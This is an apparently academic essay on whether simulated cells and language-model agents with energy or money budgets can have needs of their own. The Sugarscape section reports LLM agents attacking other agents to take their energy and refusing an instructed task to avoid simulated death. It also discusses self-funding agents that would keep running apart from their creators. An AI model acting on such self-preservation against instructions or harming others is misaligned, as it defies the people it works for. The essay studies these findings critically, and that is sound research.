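In the original run, a closed chain of links formed a membrane around the catalyst after six rounds. The membrane's links keep breaking up, which leaves gaps. Spare links are usually drifting inside, because the catalyst keeps making them and the membrane holds them in. When one reaches a gap, it bonds with the ends of the chain and repairs the membrane.

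More than twenty years later, the computer scientist Barry McMullin tried to reproduce this result and found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and results (*Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin 1997). Varela let him examine old, unpublished FORTRAN code, which contained a rule that no description of the model had mentioned. This rule stops free links from bonding near an existing chain. Without it, free links tend to bond with one another inside the cell, leaving too few to fill the gaps. McMullin and Varela (1997) built a new version with the missing rule and concluded that the rule was critical to the model's autopoietic behaviour.

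The missing rule does not make the repair fake, since real membranes also depend on chemical rules that cells did not create. But it shows how much the cell's persistence depended on how its programmers set up its world. The model's rules also include no way to make the catalyst. A bacterium produces its own enzymes, but the simulated cell could never replace its catalyst if someone removed it from the grid. So the membrane produces itself in its own domain, but only with the help of a catalyst that the cell does not produce.

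Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki later extended the model to a cell that moves. Its membrane breaks and heals unevenly when one side has more substrate, and the cell gradually drifts up the gradient. It has no sensors and nothing like a flagellum, so its movement is a by-product of its repairs. This is the moving cell that Froese and Ziemke discussed.

McMullin's later review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis* (2004), lists what such models had not yet achieved. For instance, nobody had shown simulated autopoietic cells undergoing substantial Darwinian evolution, and it was unclear how the models related to laboratory chemistry.

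### Virtual fires and virtual deaths

A common objection is that simulating something does not create it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared virtual life to a virtual forest fire in an abstract that appeared in The Observer's *Notes from the Editor*, part of a newsletter on autopoiesis. He argued that a computer model might predict and explain life completely, but it could no more be alive than the virtual fire could be hot. He did not extend this objection to synthetic life made in a laboratory.

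Unlike a simulated fire, which burns nothing, a simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. The simulated membrane may be more like the calculator if self-production is only a pattern of dependence among parts, but it is more like the fire if self-production also involves holding matter together against decay.

The strongest reason for comparing the simulated cell to the fire is what happens when the cell dies. If its membrane loses too many links and the catalyst drifts away, the computer goes on updating the grid as before, and it stores the scattered particles as reliably as it stored the cell. The computer was doing the physical work all along, and the simulated repairs did nothing to preserve the charges in its memory. In ordinary computer memory, those charges leak away within a fraction of a second unless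 a circuit keeps refreshing them, and the circuit refreshes every part of the grid whether or not a membrane is there.

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* points out that the minimal model of autopoiesis covered only organization, not energy or thermodynamics. The absence of physical precariousness therefore comes from the model rather than from a programming mistake, and a more detailed simulation would not necessarily correct it. Such a simulation could represent the cell's energy, but the computer would still supply the real electricity. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the strongest sense, a body budgets energy to build and maintain itself. She concluded that this sense rules out virtual life but allows artificial life made from chemicals.

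Froese has also argued that a virtual agent cannot die, because it is nothing more than its formal organization. If someone saves the state of the program and loads it again, exactly the same agent returns. A dead bacterium never returns, and even a perfect copy would be another bacterium. Froese concludes that precariousness requires disintegration to be irrevocable, not just possible.

This argument is weaker than the one about physical work. It relies on treating the virtual agent as a description that many computers could run, but the bacterium as one particular piece of matter. We could equally identify the agent with a single run on a single machine. That run ends for good when the program stops, and a second run would be a copy. Carlos Gershenson, a complexity scientist, has defended roughly this view, arguing that replacing an organism, natural or artificial, does not undo the loss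 of the original. The argument about physical work avoids this problem because the virtual cell's repairs never kept the computer going, however we count individuals.

### What Rosen claimed to prove

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave a more ambitious reason for doubting that software could be alive. He argued that computation cannot fully capture living organization, which would mean that even a perfectly written program leaves part of it out.

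Rosen's model of an organism is called an (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* explains it by distinguishing what a thing is made from, its material cause, from what does the making, its efficient cause. In a cell, nutrients are the material and enzymes do the making. The system has three steps:

- *f*, the metabolism, turns nutrients *A* into products *B*.
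- Φ, the repair process, uses *B* to replace *f*.
- *B* in turn brings about the replacement of Φ from *f*.

In symbols, with *a* for the nutrients and *b* for the products,

*f*(*a*) = *b*, Φ(*b*) = *f*, β(*f*) = Φ,

where β is a function that, under certain mathematical conditions, *b* itself determines. Nutrients come from outside, but everything that does any making comes from within. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. He defined a machine, or mechanism, as a system whose every model a computer can simulate, and he claimed to prove that no machine can be closed in this way. Organisms are closed, so they are not machines, and every organism must have at least one model that no computer can simulate. This doesn't prevent a computer from imitating some of what an organism does.

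Rosen's claim seems to conflict with the 1974 simulation. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) credit Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis with showing that autopoietic systems are a special case of (M,R)-systems. If so, and if Rosen was right, no computer could fully simulate an autopoietic system, yet Varela and his colleagues presented a program as doing so. But nothing in the 1974 model makes the catalyst, so the simulated cell is not closed to efficient causation and is not a counterexample to Rosen's claim.

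Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, find that Rosen's proof rests on two assumptions, and they reject both. The first is that, for mechanisms, analyzing a system into parts is the inverse of building a model from separate components. The second concerns how Rosen's abstract diagrams relate to more detailed models of the same machine.

Much of the apparent difficulty also comes from leaving out time. The three equations are circular if we read them all at once, because we need *f* to get *b*, *b* to get Φ's output, and that output is *f*. But the enzymes in a cell don't make themselves. They make the enzymes the cell will have in an hour, and a program can calculate that step by step. *Closing the Loop* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2024) adds time to a later relative of Rosen's model and shows that the result is formally equivalent to a set of communicating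 automata, which are abstract computing machines. A defender of Rosen could object that adding time changes the model, but it also makes the model more like a cell.

*Genealogies of organizational closure*, which traces links between Rosen's work and Varela's, makes a more cautious claim. It accepts that computers can simulate specific aspects of living things, and denies only that a rule-following procedure could fully describe how living things produce the conditions of their own existence.

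The dispute over Rosen's proof matters less to whether an engineered system can have needs than both sides tend to think. Even if the proof fails and a program can calculate everything a bacterium will ever do, the program would not take in sugar. If the proof succeeds, it shows that some feature of organisms cannot be computed, but not that this feature is what makes sugar good for a bacterium.

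### Bishop and Nasuto's case against computation

Bishop and Nasuto combine Rosen's argument with an older argument about interpretation. They write about consciousness, but they ground it in an organism's stake in its own existence, so most of their reasoning also applies to needs.

One argument that a program can only model self-production starts from an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only if both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if we read 5 volts as "true", but "or" if we read 0 volts as "true". The argument's proponents conclude that what a device computes depends on an observer, whereas a cell's metabolism does not. They also hold that a simulation could count as the real thing only if it were the same kind of physical process, and a pattern of voltages is not metabolism.

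The gate example shows that the labels are optional, but not that the pattern of causes is, since the output voltage depends on the inputs whatever anyone calls them. Ryota Kanai has made this reply. Bishop and Nasuto answer that somebody must still decide which patterns count as the right ones, so "the right organization" is an abstraction. But "metabolism" is an abstraction in the same sense. Bacteria and whales metabolize in very different ways, and a biologist decides what they must have in common to count as metabolizing. If this doesn't make a whale's metabolism depend on the observer, it shouldn't make a computer's causal organization depend on one either.

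They take the claim that closure is all-or-nothing from Rosen's student Aloisius Louie, and infer that nobody could reach it by adding mechanical parts one at a time. This doesn't follow, because an electrical circuit is also either open or closed, and adding the last piece of wire closes it. If machines can't achieve closure, it must be for some reason other than closure being all-or-nothing.

Their point about physical identity is much better. It supports the conclusion that a simulated cell is not physically precarious in the way a real one is, and it doesn't depend on Rosen. They also allow that a non-biological system could have the right physical dynamics, so the point doesn't exclude machines in general.

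### If life is an organization

Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to the 1974 paper, that most definitions of life list either its ingredients or its typical characteristics, such as growth and reproduction. Maturana and Varela instead defined life by its organization, and *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* quotes them as saying that different kinds of components can realize the same organization. If that is right, it seems arbitrary to accept proteins as components and refuse particles on a grid. Maturana and Varela did restrict *life* to autopoiesis in physical space, but this implies that autopoiesis could occur in some other space.

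In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos accept non-molecular domains only if their components, like molecules, are unstable and transform one another. The 1974 grid has these features to some extent, because its links form and decay, but most software lacks them.

Villalobos and Dewhurst's physical Turing machine is a much simpler example. The machine may later read what it has written on its tape, so its operations feed back into one another, which they count as operational closure. The machine's own structure also determines how it responds to any symbol, even one that somebody else puts on the tape. Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that computers need not be controlled from outside.

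"It's only a computer" is no argument against autonomy. But if someone stops the machine halfway through a calculation, it and its tape stay as they are. The operations depend on one another to occur in a certain order, but none of the machine's parts depends on the operations to exist, so the machine is not precarious.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further and says that life is computational. In *Survival*, an online chapter from Antikythera, he argues that an organism has to construct itself, and that open-ended evolution requires a constructor of the kind the mathematician John von Neumann described. In his view, this constructor must also be a general-purpose computer. He adds that once a system can compute, its underlying physics doesn't matter to the computation.

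His best-known evidence is an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2024:

1. A computer fills a large number of short tapes with random bytes. A few of the possible bytes work as instructions, including ones that copy a byte from one place to another.
2. It picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end and runs them as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself.
3. It separates the two tapes, returns them to the rest and picks another pair.

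No rule rewards copying, and little seems to happen for a long time. Then a program arises that copies itself onto any tape it interacts with, and its descendants take over.

This is an impressive result about how replication can begin, but it is weaker evidence of self-production, because a tape keeps its contents without doing anything. A replicator that stopped copying would remain intact until another program overwrote it. McMullin's informal test for autopoiesis is whether a network makes a boundary that could keep it separate from another network with the same organization. The replicators fail this test because the experimenters fixed where each tape begins and ends. The 1974 cell does better, since two such cells on one grid would each make their own membrane.

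Agüera y Arcas also writes that life can never be self-sufficient, because computation needs energy and self-construction needs matter. An enactivist would accept this. Even if physics is irrelevant to what a bacterium computes, it still affects whether the bacterium survives to compute it. A follow-up, *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, examines what self-replicators would require under real physics rather than the invented rules of a simulation.

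### Minary

In *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, Connor and Defant (2026) claim to have the first provably autopoietic computational system. Daniel Connor works at Autopoetic, the company that supported the work, and a patent is pending.

Minary combines the judgements of several "perspectives", such as an artist, a technician and a critic, on several topics. Each perspective has a fixed competency on each topic, and the program stores a correction for each pairing. In a simplified version with one topic, it works like this:

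1. A signal *x* arrives. Each perspective responds with *x*, minus its competency, plus its stored correction.
2. The program averages the responses.
3. It subtracts each perspective's response from the average, and moves that perspective's stored correction a small step towards the difference.

Suppose there are two perspectives, with competencies of 0.5 and 0.9, and no corrections yet. If *x* is 0.7, they respond with 0.2 and −0.2. The average is 0, and the differences are −0.2 and +0.2. If *x* is 0.3, they respond with −0.2 and −0.6. The average is −0.4, but the differences are again −0.2 and +0.2. The signal always cancels out, so over time the corrections settle at −0.1 and +0.1. For the full system, Connor and Defant prove that the corrections converge to a single stable distribution and give a formula for its average.

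They regard the table of corrections as the system's identity. They argue that because the signal cancels out, only the system's internal workings produce the table, so the system produces itself. Its output still responds to the signal, as an autopoietic system has to respond to its environment.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A clock's hands also move independently of the weather, but the clock does not make itself. Autopoiesis requires the products to keep the producing processes going, and the table of corrections does not do this. If somebody set every correction to zero, the program would carry on averaging, and the convergence proof guarantees that it would build the table up again. In the 1974 model, by contrast, if a cell lost its whole membrane, its supply of spare links would drift away.

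The perspectives also do not make a boundary. Connor and Defant say that taking part in the procedure defines one, but the programmer wrote the procedure. The lack of a self-made boundary might not be decisive by itself. In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Kliska and Nehaniv question whether a self-producing system needs a closed boundary and describe a branching one in three dimensions, although their system does produce its own structure.

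Connor and Defant anticipate the objection that updating numbers is not production, and ask what else computational self-production could be. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, copies itself without maintaining itself, and no running program makes its own hardware. They say that requiring a program to do so would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition. But a program can meet a stricter standard than theirs without making its own hardware. Minary doesn't meet this standard, but the membrane on the grid does, because it keeps its own repair going even though it doesn't make the computer or the rules.

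### A program whose memory fades

Villalobos and Dewhurst suggested that someone could design a precarious Turing machine but said little about how. An engineer could make the circuit that refreshes a computer's memory refresh the part storing the simulated cell only while the cell's membrane is intact. If the membrane stayed broken for too long, the charges in that memory would leak away, and the cell and the instructions for running it would be lost. The cell's repairs to its membrane would then help to maintain something physical, the stored charges.

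Unlike the 1974 model, such a program would be precarious, although it would not meet Froese's requirement that the loss be irrevocable if it had a backup. It would still lack adaptivity because, as in Bourgine and Stewart's membrane, nothing detects the damage. A programmer could add a mechanism that detected the damage and slowed the decay, and the program might then satisfy Di Paolo's definition.

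We would be as uncertain whether the program's survival mattered to it as we are about a bacterium. Some people will also think it matters that the program's memory would fade only because an engineer had connected the refresh circuit to the membrane, much as the Truss Link robots fall apart only because of an instruction.

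## Do language-model agents that can run out of energy or money have anything at stake?

The program whose memory fades is imaginary, but researchers have built programs that stop when a budget runs out, many of them language-model agents. A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the model in this strict sense is a function that does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot.

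In a language-model agent, software repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and includes the results in the next call. Ending one run may therefore leave the model, the software and the agent's stored memory untouched.

### The enactive case against language models

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, who helped develop the theory of self-sustaining habits, and his colleagues proposed three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual. Its norms must follow from what it needs to keep doing so. It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and regulate them by those norms. When a nurse looks after a patient, for example, the care serves the patient's needs, but the patient isn't acting because the nurse is the source of the care.

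In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to systems like ChatGPT and conclude that language models fail the first two and partly fail the third. People build the models and keep them running. It is unclear whether the individual would be the text, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. Answering a prompt also leaves a trained model's weights unchanged.

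They also argue that the model has no norms of its own, because developers chose the measure of error that its training minimizes and the model does not deteriorate if it answers badly. They add that models never detect their own mistakes until somebody prompts them to check. That is no longer true, since models trained to write out their reasoning often correct themselves partway through. But developers also chose what that training would reward, so the main argument still holds.

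The remaining condition is harder to apply. Although a chatbot looks purely reactive because it waits for a prompt, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and agent software can give it a memory, plans and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions shift the source of the interaction towards the machine. An agent that works for hours after a single instruction shifts it further, though it would still be working to somebody else's standard.

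Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. People wrote the training text for their own purposes, and the model's output inherits the structure of those purposes. Further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. A model can write a moving plea for food without being hungry, because hungry people have written such pleas. The model needs a great deal of hardware and energy, so Barandiaran and Almendros don't think of it as bodiless, but it does nothing to maintain either.

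This verdict depends on a demanding definition of agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, puts enactivist accounts at one end of a spectrum and accounts that identify agents by their behaviour at the other. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models may already count as "autonomous agents" if the term only means automatic systems that are good at a series of tasks. Froese, who helped to write the enactive design principles, has also moved away from their verdict. According to Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, he now argues that the most advanced language models are a non-biological form of sense-making, with a body that technology provides.

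Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a conclusion similar to Barandiaran and Almendros's by examining language. They reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing whose essential features a model could capture. They treat language as something people do, which involves embodiment, participation and precariousness. Someone who apologizes to a friend, for example, speaks as a particular person with a past, the friend's reaction affects what they say next, and the friendship may end if the apology goes wrong. A chatbot can produce the same words, but Birhane and McGann hold that it has nothing at stake. They leave open whether some future artificial system could be a linguistic agent.

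### Agents that seek energy without a survival goal

If a language model lacks precariousness, an obvious response is to give it something to lose. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid.

The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 squares and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed put. It gained 50 units by reaching an energy source, and it could use 150 to produce another agent. It could also give energy to its neighbours, or kill them and take theirs. When an agent ran out of energy, the program removed it. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

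The agents sought energy anyway. The best forager, which used GPT-4.1, collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In a separate test with plenty of energy, agents using GPT-4o-mini also reproduced without being instructed to.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources on the grid. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials, although it was running out of energy too. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials, so small differences between models mean little.

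In another experiment, the instructions told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When a lethal poison zone lay across the route, compliance changed as follows:

| Model | Safe route | Through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
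| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. That may be right, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to hesitate, because the instructions warned that an agent that stepped on poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure. The models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually stopped them.

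Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to the human text in their training. People often write about getting food, avoiding danger and competing for resources, and a model that learns to predict such writing also learns the reasoning in it. This explanation is convincing, but it means that the tendency to seek energy came from training and not from the energy count.

The instructions also gave the models many cues for a survival story. They said that agents "die", offered them the chance to "attack and kill" one another, and asked them at every step to describe their thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami found comparable behaviour when they left out the word "kill", but the agents could still die, and a model can recognize a survival story without being told that the goal is to survive.

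When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it wasn't just playing to win. People also behave differently when they learn that a danger isn't real. But here the added sentence changed only the description of the danger, because the program would still remove the agent at zero energy.

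### When every token costs energy

In the Sugarscape experiments an agent could think for as long as it liked without using any energy. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, removed this advantage by charging agents for every token they generated. One call to a model cost

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters. If a model with 4 billion parameters wrote 2,000 tokens, it would pay 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 units. A model with 9 billion would pay 90 for the same number.

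Agents gained energy by answering exam questions, with 200, 500 or 800 units for each question depending on its difficulty. Their tokens used up energy even if the answer was wrong. An agent that ran out of energy became inactive, but another agent could reactivate it with a donation. Five agents, each using a different small model, ran together for 30 rounds, and Hansen and colleagues repeated each version of the experiment for a total of five runs.

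Unlike the Sugarscape agents, these agents had instructions to survive. They also had the goal of maximizing their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version.

In the competitive version, no agent donated. The three smallest models stayed active throughout every run, while the two larger ones always ran out of energy. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest, was active for an average of 5.2 rounds because it gained only 0.38 units of energy for each unit it used.

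In the cooperative version, an agent using Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its turns donating, and nearly all the donations went to the two largest models. This kept Qwen3.5-9B active for 10.4 rounds on average, but the Gemma agent now ran out of energy in two of the five runs. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting more energy per token from larger models, no agent ran out in either version and none donated. The agents seem to have used donations to revive one another rather than to share surplus energy.

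This design resembles metabolism more closely than Sugarscape does, because deciding what to do uses the same energy budget as doing it, just as a bacterium uses its own energy for sensing and signalling. But the energy was still a number that the program kept. The agents' correct answers did nothing to supply the electricity that ran the computers, and Hansen and colleagues say that they use "survival" only as an analogy.

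The agents' willingness to give energy away also shows that their priorities came from their instructions. When one sentence about whose energy to maximize was changed, the Gemma agent went from never donating to donating in more than a quarter of its turns. Self-sacrifice doesn't prove that an agent has no needs, since parents go hungry to feed their children. But the agents' efforts to stay active can't be evidence of a need either, because they were instructed to stay active.

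### A mortal agent that asks for protection

Chen and Chen take Birhane and McGann's objection as a specification. They define "synthetic linguistic agency" as the combination of embodiment, participation and precariousness in one continuing artificial individual. In their sense, a system is precarious if it meets the following conditions:

- It regulates something on which its continued organization, integrity or capacity depends.
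- This can deteriorate or fail, and the system's own actions affect how it changes.
- These changes in turn affect what the system does later.

This standard is more permissive than Di Paolo's definition because it doesn't require the system's processes to run down without one another's support. Chen and Chen find that six existing systems meet it, including the Sugarscape agents. An ordinary chatbot with no memory meets none of Birhane and McGann's three conditions, and a personal assistant that remembers its user meets only one, participation.

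They then built an "embodied mortal agent" to study what each condition contributes. Another program converts each English request into numbers that represent its style, and the agent then chooses among four actions: stay silent, refuse but ask for protection, answer and ask for protection, or answer and offer the answer in exchange for protection. The agent isn't a language model, and the wording of each reply is fixed.

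The agent's simulated body starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall. Each encounter includes four episodes of wear, and a partner who agrees to protect the agent prevents all four. A single episode removes on average

1 + (1 − *h*/350)

units, where *h* is the agent's current health. At full health an unprotected encounter therefore costs a silent agent about 4 units, and at half health about 6. An agent that never spoke would last about 60 encounters. Asking for protection costs 0.25 units at full health, and answering as well brings the cost to 1.75. An agent at full health that answers and gets protection thus loses 1.75 units instead of 4, but if the partner refuses, it loses about 5.75.

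Some partners usually protect the agent if it answers a polite request with an appeal for help and a businesslike one with an offer of exchange. Others usually protect it if it swaps those replies. The agent has to learn from experience which reply works, and it chooses the action it expects will keep it alive longest. This is a form of homeostatic reward, except that the agent can only slow its decline, not recover.

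Chen and Chen compared agents that had been through 60 encounters. Those that used everything they had learned lived about 1.4 to 1.6 encounters longer than those that ignored differences between partners and styles of request, on top of a remaining life of about 27. The better-informed agents' choices also depended on their health, so one close to death might respond differently to the same request than a healthy one would.

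To isolate precariousness, Chen and Chen copied each of 400 experienced agents into three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the program restored the agent's health after each encounter. In the third, its health never changed. Agents in the last two conditions earned points for winning protection instead. In all three, choosing the right reply raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. Where health could change, the right reply also added about 0.3 encounters to the agent's expected life, but only the agents whose damage accumulated carried this gain into the next encounter.

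The comparison shows clearly that an agent can learn to use language effectively even if its words have no lasting effect on its body. But the gain disappeared as a result of the design, because the program had just erased the damage. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show whether lasting damage matters to the agent.

Chen and Chen also chose the initial health, the rate of damage, the four actions and the partners' habits in advance. They gave the agent an accurate model of its own body and built in the rule that it should prefer a longer life. They acknowledge that self-production, organizational closure and norms that come from a system's own organization would be a stronger achievement, which they did not attempt.

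### Agents that pay for their own computing

Money could connect an agent's success to something outside a simulation. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss AI systems that could earn enough to pay for their own operation, so that they would keep running even if their creators lost interest. Such an agent breaks even if

E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is what it costs to operate over the same period, including the cost of failed attempts.

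Breaking even in this sense doesn't guarantee survival, because it concerns only averages. Suppose an agent costs 10 dollars a day to run and has a 12 per cent chance each day of earning 100 dollars. It earns 12 dollars a day on average, so it more than breaks even. But if it starts with 50 dollars, the chance that it will earn nothing in the first five days and run out is 0.88⁵, or about 53 per cent. Similarly, a bacterium can starve in water that is rich in sugar on average if it crosses too long a stretch without any.

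In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long under realistic conditions, though they expected this to change. If an agent did support itself, its work would help keep it running, and it would lose its access to computers if it stopped earning. This would be true whether or not its instructions mentioned survival.

The agent would still depend on much that its earnings do not maintain. Other people would make and repair the computers, and a company might own the model and offer it to thousands of other customers. The company hosting the agent could also shut it down however much money it had. This dependence doesn't by itself rule out a need, since a bacterium doesn't make its own sugar or water either. But a bacterium uses sugar to rebuild itself, whereas the agent's money mostly pays to run a system that is already complete.

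### What ceases to exist when the budget reaches zero?

The same question can be put to all these agents. If the budget runs out, what is gone, and what could somebody start again?

| System | What stops at zero? | What is left? | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape agent | Its part in the simulation | The model and the researchers' records | Yes, if someone restores its last state |
| Energy Society agent | Calls to its model | The model, its memory and its place in the group | Yes, after a donation |
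| Chen and Chen's mortal agent | That run of its life | The program and saved copies of the agent | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Self-funding agent | Its access to computers | The model, and its memory while someone stores it | Yes, if someone pays and the memory survives |
| Starved bacterium | Its metabolism, and then its structure | Dead matter | No |

A Sugarscape agent's state is little more than its position, energy, age and brief notes from its last three steps, so anyone with this information could put it back on the grid. Chen and Chen call death in their simulation irreversible, which is true within a single run. But their experiment depended on running copies of the same agent through several futures, so when one copy died, the saved original could be run again.

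The best reply is Gershenson's argument that replacing an individual does not undo its loss. A particular running agent might end for good when its money runs out, even if a program with the same memories starts up the next day.

This reply shows that the existence of a backup doesn't settle the matter. But it doesn't show that the agent has anything at stake, because many things end for good without having anything at stake. A particular performance of a song never happens again, and neither does a particular run of a spreadsheet program. To have a need, the agent must also keep itself from falling apart through its own activity. It is doubtful that a running agent does this, because in many designs nothing runs between calls to the model. During that time the agent consists of stored text and settings, which stay the same whether the next call comes in a second or a year.

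Being able to resume after a pause doesn't rule out having needs. Clinics can freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, but a thawed embryo without nutrients breaks down, and supplying nutrients later won't restore it. By contrast, most of the agents in the table only pause when they run out of energy, and can resume when it is restored.

An engineer could try to make the loss permanent by deleting every copy. That would make the agent more fragile but not precarious, because a stored file stays intact without the agent's activity. Chen and Chen mention a more radical possibility called mortal computation, in which an agent's persistence depends on the particular hardware that runs it. If what the agent had learned could not be copied from that hardware, damage to the hardware could end the agent permanently. The agent would be precarious only if the hardware also deteriorated whenever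 the agent stopped maintaining it.

A self-funding agent running on ordinary computers could come closer to having something at stake. Suppose it rents the only storage that holds its memory, and the owner erases the storage when payments stop. Its earnings would then preserve something it would otherwise lose for good. If its memory also determined how it earned money, the memory and the earning would each keep the other going, as habits and movements do in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot.

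If anything here needed money, it would be that pattern of remembering and earning. The model would still serve other customers after the pattern ended, much as the robot's wheels stay intact when a habit dies. Qu and colleagues add that an agent might persist as a lineage of copies instead of a single installation. One copy could then run out of money without ending the lineage, so a need of the lineage would not necessarily be a need of each copy.

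### Survival behaviour without a stake

An agent can act as if its survival were at stake when it isn't. An organism can also need something without acting to get it. For example, a bacterium with a mutation that prevents it from swimming still needs sugar. Behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence of a need.

Most animals' behaviour is good evidence of what they need, because natural selection has linked the two. Animals that ignored food left few descendants. But the link can fail. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they can detect but can't use. This is a mistake by the standard of what keeps them alive, because they will starve if they find nothing else.

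A language model may act to preserve itself because it learned survival behaviour from the writings of creatures with needs, rather than because it has needs of its own. We could test whether agents respond to what they are told or to their actual situation by telling one agent, whose memory is safe, that it will lose its only memory if it fails a task, and telling another, whose memory is at risk, that its memory is safe. If only the first tried to keep its memory, we would know that the description controlled their behaviour. This alone wouldn't show that the agents had nothing to lose, because people also respond to false information about danger. To find out whether they had anything to lose, we would have to look at how they store and maintain their memory.

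Survival behaviour can cause trouble whether or not the agent has anything at stake. Masumori and Ikegami worry about agents that abandon their tasks when they seem to be in danger, such as an agent that fails to collect the treasure because it refuses to cross the poison.

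## Is a need only derived if a designer put it there?

People designed every machine in the earlier sections, which could be a reason to deny that the machines' needs are their own. In *Identity and Self as Physical Signatures of Life in Dictyostelium*, Roth (2026) describes a computer programmed to block viruses and unauthorized changes. The computer seems to protect its own identity, but Roth objects that it only carries out its designers' intentions, because they wrote the rules.

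If a designer's involvement were enough to disqualify a need, no engineered system could have needs of its own, however it worked. But people can mean several things by calling a need "derived", and Roth's example runs them together:

- A need is derived in origin if a designer gave it to the system.
- It is derived in standard if someone outside the system decides what counts as meeting it, and could decide otherwise without harming the system.
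- It is derived in upkeep if the system continues only because others look after it.

A thermostat's "need" to keep a room at 20 degrees is derived in all these ways, but other cases are mixed. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) mentions varieties of hen that no longer sit on their eggs because breeders have removed the instinct. Designers are therefore partly responsible for these hens' present form, and the hens would soon die out if people stopped incubating their eggs. But breeders cannot change what nourishes a hen just by declaring something to be food.

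People also apply standards to things that nobody designed. Hikers may say that a river needs to fall by half a metre before they can cross it. Taller hikers would choose a different level, which would make no difference to the river.

| Case | Did a designer give it the need? | Could someone change the standard without harming it? | Does it depend on others' upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
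| Solar-powered weather buoy that turns off its radio at low charge | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| River that "needs" to fall | No | Yes | No |
| Laying hen | Partly | No | Yes |
| Patient on dialysis | No | No | Yes |
| Wild bacterium | No | No | No |

A system can have needs of its own even if it depends on others for upkeep, as newborn babies do. Such dependence counts against a machine only if people do all of its maintenance, as mechanics do for a car. The enactivists' distinction between intrinsic and derived needs concerns whether the standard for what a system needs comes from the system itself or from outside. This leaves open whether a need's origin also matters.

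### The parity argument

Organisms didn't choose their needs either. This gives defenders of machines an argument from parity:

1. An evolutionary history that began long before any particular bacterium existed made that bacterium dependent on sugar.
2. The bacterium's need for sugar is nevertheless its own.
3. So a need can belong to a system even though something outside the system gave it that need.
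4. So the fact that a designer gave a machine a need doesn't show that the need isn't the machine's own.

The conclusion is modest. A robot vacuum cleaner may still have no needs, but the reason can't simply be that somebody designed it.

An animal can have needs of its own even if people bred it for their purposes. Breeders wanted eggs, but a hen's thirst still belongs to the hen. This matters for the objection that engineered needs are derived because designers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. An engineer makes a vacuum cleaner seek its dock because people want clean floors, but that purpose alone doesn't make the need derived.

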